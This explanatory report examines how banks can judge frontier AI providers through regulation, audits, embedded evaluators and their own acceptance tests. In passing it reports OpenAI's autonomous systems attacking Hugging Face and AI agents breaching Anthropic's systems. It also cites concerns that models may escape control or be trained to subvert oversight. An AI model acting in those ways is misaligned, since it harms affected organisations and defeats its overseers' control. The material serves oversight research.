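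Three financial authorities made versions of this case between August and November 2026. In *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), Weistroffer (2026) adds that firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, as EconoTimes reports in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A bank that screens payments and an asset manager that summarises company accounts have little reason to discuss their suppliers with each other, but if both use the same model, a security flaw or an outage could affect them at the same time.

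The paper also points out that a bank can be exposed through other businesses. If it has lent to a retailer that uses a frontier model to help order stock, a long outage could affect the retailer's ability to repay, and the bank's own register of suppliers would not show this risk.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, focused on cyber attacks in an August letter to G20 finance ministers. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. According to the FSB's summary (2026), Bailey warned that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. This could damage confidence across markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). A supplier to a thousand banks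 is an attractive target because one successful attack on it could affect them all.

Bailey asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack and asked governments to support the safe release of models. Seers reported that Bailey said many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

In its November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England said advances in frontier AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It said these advances were also tying the financial system together more closely "through common technologies and providers".

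The argument relies more on plausible mechanisms than on measurement. Weistroffer calls for better data on AI use as well as stronger oversight of critical providers. In October 2025 the FSB found that financial institutions apparently made only limited use of generative AI in critical functions. British firms have since reported many more highly material AI systems from outside suppliers, although these are still a small share of the total. The case for oversight is therefore stronger for the next few years than for today, but such regimes take years to build, which is a good reason to start now.

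### The British regime

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties. It may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. It first consults the supplier and the regulators (the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA). Because the test is the damage a disruption could do, having the most capable model isn't enough to qualify a company.

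The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The Treasury estimated that about two-thirds of UK firms rely on the same few providers, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026).

Designation lets the regulators demand information, assess resilience and make rules for the supplier. The four companies must carry out resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. They must also follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. More detailed requirements cover how the supplier manages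 changes, its own suppliers and the end of a service, all of which cause difficulty for anyone who rents a frontier model.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that oversight extends only to the resilience of the systemic services that the named companies provide to finance. It also explains that designation is different from authorisation, the licence that a bank needs to operate.

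This regime leaves out much of what the bank's fraud desk depends on. If the bank reaches Claude through Bedrock and an AWS data centre fails, the regulators can ask AWS why it failed and whether AWS had tested its recovery. They have no such power over Anthropic if it retires the model. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic itself operates Claude, so a bank that buys from a designated company may still depend on one the regulators don't oversee. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, the regime covers at most the data centres Claude runs on.

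### The EU's longer list

The EU designated 19 companies as critical technology suppliers to the financial sector in November 2025, eight months before Britain designated its first four. Under DORA, three EU financial authorities jointly choose the suppliers and supervise them directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The list includes the big cloud companies, and National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* suggests that Britain has so far been more selective while keeping the option to add more companies. The EU and Britain have agreed to share information about the suppliers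 they oversee.

Under DORA, the EU's lead overseer can request documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations, and it can impose daily penalty payments on a supplier that obstructs this work. It can't order the supplier to follow a recommendation. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service, which is one reason an EU bank needs an exit plan.

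### What follows from the absence of model developers

Neither list names a company as a model developer. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all develop models, but Britain designated the cloud businesses of the first three, and DORA has no separate category for models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop many of the models that banks want, are on neither list.

Supervisors who want to know about these companies must mostly ask the banks. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the ECB and other authorities had expanded their questions about dependence on technology companies, including what a bank would do if a cloud provider became unavailable at short notice. These questions help show whether the bank is prepared. But if the supervisor asks how quickly Anthropic could restore service after an attack, the bank has to get the answer from Anthropic, and it has little bargaining power to do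 so. That weakness is what made direct oversight attractive.

No financial authority has a routine power to test how a developer would recover from an outage, or to challenge a retirement date that would force dozens of banks to revalidate their systems in the same two months. A bad update is even harder to catch. If a new version held up slightly more legitimate payments at 30 banks, each bank might see only a small rise in complaints and blame its own instructions to the model. Someone would have to compare results across the banks to find the common cause.

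British law already allows the Treasury to designate a developer. The FCA said, in an update described in Pinsent Masons' *FCA*, that this could happen depending on how the use of AI in finance develops. It also considered the regime broad enough to cover "the systemic use of a common AI model", including biased data and a lack of robustness. This is a generous interpretation of a regime about resilience. A model that gives wrong answers is still available in the ordinary sense, so the regulators would need to say whether they intend to examine its answers.

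The Treasury Committee asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated, and the four designations meet only the cloud half of that request. Starting with cloud was sensible, because an outage at AWS would stop far more of a bank's work than the loss of one model, and would probably stop some models too. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* describes an assessment, made for the FCA's board, that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030 and that concentration among model providers may become a more important source of risk.

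Designation may not keep pace with model releases. According to the timeline in the FCA's *Critical third parties*, 31 months passed between the consultation on the rules and the first designations. A second round should be faster because the rules now exist, but Anthropic released three versions of Fable in about five months. The Treasury would do better to decide in advance how much dependence would justify designating a developer, for example if several large banks could not run payments for a day without it. The regulators could then collect the relevant figures before an outage.

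### Laws aimed at frontier developers

The American state laws apply to developers whether or not a bank depends on them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because these documents are public, a bank can read them without negotiating for access.

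These documents are less useful to the fraud desk because they address "catastrophic" risk. SB 53 covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, through dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that wrongly froze 10,000 salaries would fall far below these thresholds. The documents are more useful as evidence about the developer, because a company that publishes a vague framework, or ignores its own, is probably a riskier supplier in other respects too.

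Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cyber security, public safety or national security, but they must generally describe what they removed and why. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the state's public records law doesn't give outsiders access to those reports. A bank may therefore never learn from the state that its provider has had a serious incident, so it would need the provider to agree to report such incidents to it directly.

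New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Customers will be able to read the frameworks, but the incident reports will go to a new state oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office will oversee frontier safety rather than banks' dependence on suppliers, but its staff will work in the same department as examiners who ask banks about that dependence.

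Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest in requiring checks on developers. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large frontier developers must undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Customers will then have better evidence than a developer's own description of its safety work. They will probably see the auditor's conclusion, likely with redactions, but not the working papers. Because the law concerns frontier safety, the audit is also unlikely to establish whether a model puts the right payments on hold.

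Of the four laws, only the EU's AI Act entitles some customers to information that the general public may not get. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must let them understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own duties under the Act. It must cover at least the tasks the model is meant for, acceptable uses, technical requirements, the formats and maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also agreed to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

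The right to request a model's documentation belongs to whoever builds the system that uses it. A bank that builds its own fraud assistant on an outside provider's model can request the documentation itself. If it buys the assistant from a software vendor, the vendor holds that right, and the bank has to persuade the vendor to share what it receives. Developers who release open-weight models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from providing the documentation unless the EU classes the model as posing systemic risk, so a bank that runs a smaller open model itself may have no right to it.

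Article 53 also protects trade secrets. The fuller file, which covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. A bank's validators would most like to see those evaluation results. The EU postponed the high-risk duties but left Article 53 in force, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore it.

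Legislators did not write any of these laws to keep a bank running. A bank can't use them to delay a model's retirement, or to make a developer show that it could restore service within a day. British regulators can now question AWS about similar matters, and that power is the best argument for extending the critical third party regime to a developer once enough firms depend on it.

### Does official oversight make customers careless?

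Oversight by the Bank of England could weaken banks' own checks on a supplier, because a busy risk manager may reasonably conclude that those checks are no longer needed. Something similar went wrong with credit ratings. Before 2008, regulators wrote the ratings of officially recognised agencies into their own rules, and many investors relied on those ratings instead of doing their own analysis. The Financial Stability Board later had to publish principles for reducing that reliance.

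When the regulators announced that oversight would begin, they said the new regime adds to a firm's duties without replacing any of them. A bank that skipped its own checks therefore could not use a supplier's designation as a legal defence. The rules also forbid a designated supplier from implying that the regulators have approved or endorsed it.

It is less convincing as a prediction of what people will do. Most firms in the Bank of England's survey already relied on their vendors' word and contracts, although no financial authority directly oversees the main independent model developers. Firms evidently trust suppliers without official oversight, so removing it wouldn't make them careful. A designation might still give them another reason to stop questioning a supplier, particularly in understaffed departments.

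The regulators' reply also leaves out that oversight could reduce the 300,000 hours of duplicated work, if banks no longer had to repeat every check the regulators had done. Banks ought to be able to stop asking about backup generators in an overseen data centre, but only if they learn what the tests found. The regulators require designated suppliers to communicate openly with the firms that rely on them, particularly during major incidents. How much work a bank can safely drop will depend on whether that comes to include useful test results. The bank should still run its own tests of the fraud assistant, because no overseer of AWS or Anthropic will know which payments the bank's customers usually make.

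## What can an independent audit of a provider show?

A bank that asks a frontier AI provider for evidence that the provider can be trusted will usually get a set of documents, some written by outsiders and the rest by the provider. They are worth reading because the bank can't inspect the provider and has few other ways to learn about it. But each document is evidence about something narrow, and none of them covers the bank's own fraud desk.

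### The documents a provider can offer

Bank staff will know the SOC 2 report best. In it, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, which are routine safeguards such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. The company describes the system to be examined and chooses which subjects to include besides security, which every report covers. The optional subjects are availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of processing, so a bank that worries about outages should check that its provider included availability. It should also ask for a "type 2" report, for which the accountants test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A "type 1" report covers only the design of the controls on a single day.

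Even a clean type 2 report can miss failures, because accountants test only samples. Suppose 400 people left the provider during the year and it closed 20 of their accounts late. An accountant who checks 25 leavers at random will find no late closure about one time in four. Many reports also exclude the provider's suppliers, so a bank that buys directly from Anthropic may need a separate report on the cloud company whose data centres run the model.

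An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI. The standard, published in December 2023, requires a company to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and correct problems. The company hires a certification body to check that it does this, and the body returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. Two certified companies can sell models with very different error rates, because the standard sets no minimum for results. A bank that relies on a certified company should ask for its "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has adopted and justifies leaving out the others.

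The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in 2025. The matrix contains 243 control objectives and divides responsibility for them among the companies in the supply chain, including the customer. A bank that buys its fraud assistant from a software vendor can use it to see which safeguards to expect from each company. Companies can publish their answers in the alliance's registry, STAR for AI. Level 1 requires a company to fill in a questionnaire about itself, and level 2 also requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A level 1 entry therefore relies on the provider's own account, although the standard format makes it easier to compare with a competitor's.

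Providers also publish a system card with most new frontier models. It describes the model's abilities, the risks the provider looked for and how the safeguards performed. System cards often cite outside testers, some of whom had access to non-public information (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Some outside evaluators publish their own reports, usually on whether a particular safety claim is correct.

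| Document | What the bank can learn | Period covered | Who pays | What the bank still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, type 2 | Whether the provider's controls worked | Usually 3 to 12 past months | Provider | How often the model wrongly holds a payment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the provider has an orderly process for managing AI | Three years, with annual visits | Provider | Whether that process produced a model fit for screening payments |
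| STAR for AI entry | Which listed controls the provider reports having | Date of the questionnaire, plus the certificate at level 2 | Provider | Whether the controls suit its own use and, at level 1, whether anyone checked them |
| System card | How one model did in the provider's tests | That model at release | Provider | How the model does with the bank's instructions and cases |
| Outside evaluator's report | Whether a particular safety claim holds up | The models or months examined | Varies, and some evaluators take no fee | Error rates on its payments, and how long the model will remain available |

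Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that certificates and outside evaluations strengthen confidence in individual technical claims, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking a developer's overall governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. A bank can have a provider's certificates and evaluations and still not know whether the provider's managers would delay a release if their safety staff objected.

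### The October intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security start-up, announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. Cathedral said the agents got in within 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the trained parameters), source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

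A provider's certificates can be accurate even if it suffers an intrusion like this. A SOC 2 report covers the system the company describes. For an AI provider, that is naturally the service customers use, so payroll or staff chat may fall outside it. Accountants may confirm that the provider reviewed its software suppliers every year, but a provider can do those reviews faithfully and still miss the flaw an attacker will use. The accountants don't normally try to break in themselves, and companies hire penetration testers to do that.

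According to Anthropic, the text of the bank's fraud alerts was safe. The contact details still matter, because a criminal who knows which engineer manages the bank's account could pose as Anthropic's support team and ask for the access key. A bank reading a provider's security report should therefore check whether it covers the systems that hold the bank's details, and ask when outside testers last attacked those systems and what they found.

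### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the fullest proposal so far for an assessment more demanding than certification. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", so a researcher's tests through the same interface as any customer aren't an audit in this sense, though they may be valuable.

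Their audits would address misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes unreliable performance that harms users or other people, so the wrongly frozen deposit could in principle count. Auditors would also examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a sound model can still cause harm if the company fails to control access to it.

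The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). An AAL-1 audit lasts a limited time, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors, and mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. The paper equates this level with current best practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

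AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors at these levels would make even fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, they would verify claims continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose a provider claims that it never trains models on its business customers' prompts. At AAL-1, auditors might read the policy and look at the settings engineers show them. At AAL-2, they might also search the records of training data and interview the people who assembled it. To reach AAL-4, they would need a way to know that there were no hidden records. A bank that reads "independently audited" in a sales document should find out which of these checks the auditors did.

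Brundage and colleagues argue that shared audits would spare customers from each evaluating a frontier system alone, much as standard assurance reports helped companies adopt cloud computing. Shared audits would cut much of the duplicated questioning that banks do now, but banks would still need local checks. The paper excludes companies that only use someone else's model from its proposal, and recommends separate assessments for particular sectors and uses. For the bank, these include testing the fraud assistant on its own cases.

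The proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they examine. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before doing certain work. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Governments would set minimum requirements for competence and independence, accredit or supervise auditing firms, and penalise negligent or misleading audits. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the unredacted report, while the public might see a summary.

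The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now assess frontier developers and would presumably gain from greater demand for audits, so some caution is warranted about the benefits the paper predicts. The paper's statement that nobody can yet deliver the top two levels is easier to trust, because it goes against these organizations' interests.

### Auditors on the provider's payroll

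Banks employ internal auditors, who examine the rest of the organisation and report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues argue that frontier developers should do the same. Internal auditors can in principle see everything, and a company has less reason to fear that its secrets will leak with them. They can also examine how decisions are made between releases, when outside testers have often finished their work.

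Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest, because models and methods of attack keep changing. Findings about access controls, logging and incident response stay valid longer, and findings about who can stop a release stay valid longest, since companies rarely change their committees. For a bank, the findings on logging and incident response are probably the most valuable, because they bear on whether the provider would notice a failure and recover.

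Gomez and colleagues take seriously the concern that internal auditors may not be independent, particularly at fast-moving companies still run by their founders. They favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is already a step in this direction, since it requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or its equivalent. Customers won't normally see an internal auditor's reports, but they can ask whether the provider has an internal auditor, whom that person reports to and whether the last year's audit plan covered service continuity.

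### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing could not have caught problems like the one behind the summer's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders access like an employee's.

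Anthropic went first, and six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, now have its equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, also reports that the company can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

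OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These are narrower.

| Assessor and host | People and time | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Internal tools, similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require it within set categories and decides what fits them |
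| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | One report, with no results on internal-only models | OpenAI may request it, but a committee of its foundation's board gets everything |

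METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its restrictions as an essential part of the agreement. It is probably also the most useful term for an outside reader such as a bank, which can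 then tell whether an assessor found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

Critics said that OpenAI had broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Transluce concedes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce plans a broader assessment for early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge.

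As part of its work at Anthropic, METR reviewed the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An ordinary customer could not have reached that conclusion, because METR relied on a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data.

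METR also published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR may, however, disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

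Neither publication deals with payments, so a bank shouldn't cite them as evidence about its fraud assistant. They can still help the bank plan. If the models are improving twice as fast, it should probably plan for more frequent releases, and for its approved version to become outdated or be withdrawn sooner.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

A provider picks and pays the accounting firm that writes its SOC 2 report, and it could hire a different one next year. That gives the firm a reason to avoid conclusions the provider would dislike. Auditors of company accounts have the same incentive, but they must follow laws on independence and can lose their licence. Few comparable rules yet apply to auditors of frontier developers, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for supervision of auditors and urgent work on other ways to pay them.

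Payment is less of a concern with some of the embedded assessors, but they still depend on their hosts for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of the pace of progress, apart from free use of the models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. However, OpenAI approves which Transluce staff can work there and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the board committee, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

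Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its employees have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants. The argument about authority is the most convincing. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't end its examiners' access or decide which of their findings are confidential.

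METR's conduct partly answers the criticism that it is too close to Anthropic. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. This is good evidence of METR's honesty, but it can't show what Anthropic would do after a seriously damaging report. A legal duty to undergo audits would help, and Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

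Government testers avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a provider pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Yet press reports in September 2026 suggested that the British institute might not receive new models to test. Taxpayers fund the institute, but it needs a developer's consent to test a model because no British law obliges developers to submit one. If these tests stopped, a British bank would lose one of the few checks on new models by a body that the provider doesn't pay.

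### What are the auditors checking against?

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that frontier AI has nothing comparable. Developers don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a test may mean only that the model learned to do well on that test. Cotra worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it.

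Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes. The second problem applies to the fraud assistant, because the vendor's instructions and tools affect what the analyst reads. Developers are also helping to write the criteria used to assess them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published in September.

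Assessors have begun to fill the gap. Apollo will examine specific claims at OpenAI that evidence can support or undermine, such as the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with other assessors' conditions. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. These steps make reports easier to compare, but an auditor still can't certify that a model is safe in the way an accountant can certify a set of accounts. Cotra's objection applies much less to security controls and recovery plans, which auditors have assessed for decades.

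### How long does a result stay true?

METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the review covered. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 by then, and Fable 5.2 followed four days later. METR wasn't slow for an auditor, but Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major frontier releases at about 110 days, so a careful assessment can easily take most of the time that a model is the newest version. Giving the developer time to fix problems before publication, as OpenAI's principles provide for, protects the public from attackers but delays the report further.

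Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion if any of those assumptions fails. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that change from day to day. Little of this is available to customers yet.

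A bank can apply the same idea to its own files with little effort by recording, for each document, the model version, the dates covered and the events that would make the document obsolete. A system card for Fable 5.1 would expire when the fraud desk moved to Fable 5.2. A SOC 2 report might remain useful through both releases, then need replacing when the provider moved to a different data centre.

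## What can a customer test for itself?

A bank can learn some of what a provider's documents leave out by testing the model itself. It can send the model cases and count the mistakes to see how often the model errs on similar cases. Testing can't reveal why the model made a mistake, what it would do with a message nobody thought to try, or whether the provider deletes the bank's prompts.

### An acceptance test for one task

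An acceptance test is a trial that a model must pass before an organisation uses it for a particular task. The fraud desk should build its test from payments it has held. It shouldn't treat the analysts' past decisions as the correct answers, because a model that copied their mistakes would then get a perfect score. It needs to know what happened to each payment afterwards, which means waiting a few months for victims to complain, but not so long that the cases no longer reflect current fraud.

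The bank should set its error limit before it sees any results. Suppose it decides the model may miss at most 1% of scams. A model that misses nine of 1,000 test scams seems to pass, but its true miss rate could easily be above 1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the bank can accept at most four misses in 1,000.

Missed scams and wrongly held payments need separate limits because they cost different amounts. Suppose a missed scam costs £2,000 on average, and a wrongly held payment costs £150 in delay and complaints. Two models each make 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so their accuracy is the same. One misses five scams and wrongly holds 25 genuine payments, at a cost of £13,750. The other misses 25 scams and wrongly holds five genuine payments, at a cost of £50,750. Rare but severe errors, such as holding the deposit on a flat, may also need their own limit.

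If a model does well on old cases, the bank should then run it alongside the existing process for a few weeks. The model drafts an assessment of every live alert, but the analysts decide without seeing the drafts. Once the bank knows the outcomes, it compares the drafts with the analysts' decisions. This can reveal problems that don't show up in a tidy set of old cases, such as missing data or slow answers at busy times. The bank should also test the analysts and the model together, since the customer lost the flat only because an analyst trusted a bad draft. It could give analysts some old cases with deliberately wrong drafts and count how many they catch.

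The bank has to repeat the test whenever the model version, instructions or settings change. It should hide some of the test cases from the staff who write the instructions, because they might otherwise adjust the instructions until the model passes those particular cases.

### How many cases are enough?

If a model handles n independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so a perfect score on 3,000 cases gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. At that rate, a desk that handles 2,000 alerts a day would still have two mistakes a day.

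Comparing two versions also takes a lot of cases. Suppose the current version errs on 3% of cases and the bank wants to know whether a new one errs on only 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of spotting a real one (80% power). The number of cases it needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800.

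With only 500 cases per version, the bank would expect 15 errors from one version and 10 from the other, and chance alone often produces a gap that large. It can save effort by giving both versions the same cases and looking only at those where they disagree. If the new version also makes half of the old version's errors, about 1,600 cases are enough.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose 3,000 test payments come from 300 customers, ten from each. If the model always gets a customer's ten payments all right or all wrong, the bank has only 300 independent trials, and a perfect score supports a bound no tighter than 1%. When results for the same customer are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per customer and r measures how strongly their results are correlated. With r at 0.5, the 3,000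 payments count as about 545 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.55%. The comparison of two versions loses accuracy in the same way. Running 300 alerts ten times each doesn't help much, because it mostly measures how much the model's answers vary on those 300.

The calculations also assume that the test cases resemble the real ones. If the model wrongly holds 0.1% of ordinary payments but 5% of house deposits, and deposits are a tenth of the desk's work, it wrongly holds 0.59% of payments overall. A bank that left deposits out of its test would measure about 0.1%, however many cases it ran.

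### Is it the model the bank paid for?

An acceptance test is worth little if the model the bank tested isn't the one that answers its live alerts. A company that hosts a model can save money by quantising it (storing its weights at lower numerical precision) or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for detecting such changes that needs only the text of the answers.

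The tester sends the same 25 or so prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of one). The distance between the service and the copy is the average number of matches within the copy's answers, plus the average within the service's answers, minus twice the average between the two. If answers match at 12 positions within each group but 9 between them, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Two identical models would give a distance near zero. To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

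In trials on models that the researchers had altered themselves, the test detected the change a median of 77.4% of the time. They then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Amazon Bedrock was among the companies with the most flagged services. Every service from Together AI passed; Liang co-founded that company, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. A flagged service's answers are different but not necessarily worse, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding problems.

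*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates this test and several others against a seller trying to avoid detection.

| Method | What they found | How a dishonest seller could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a program to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy on quantised copies, the same as guessing | Quantise the model |
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family, but under 5% success on details such as size | Instruct it to give another name |
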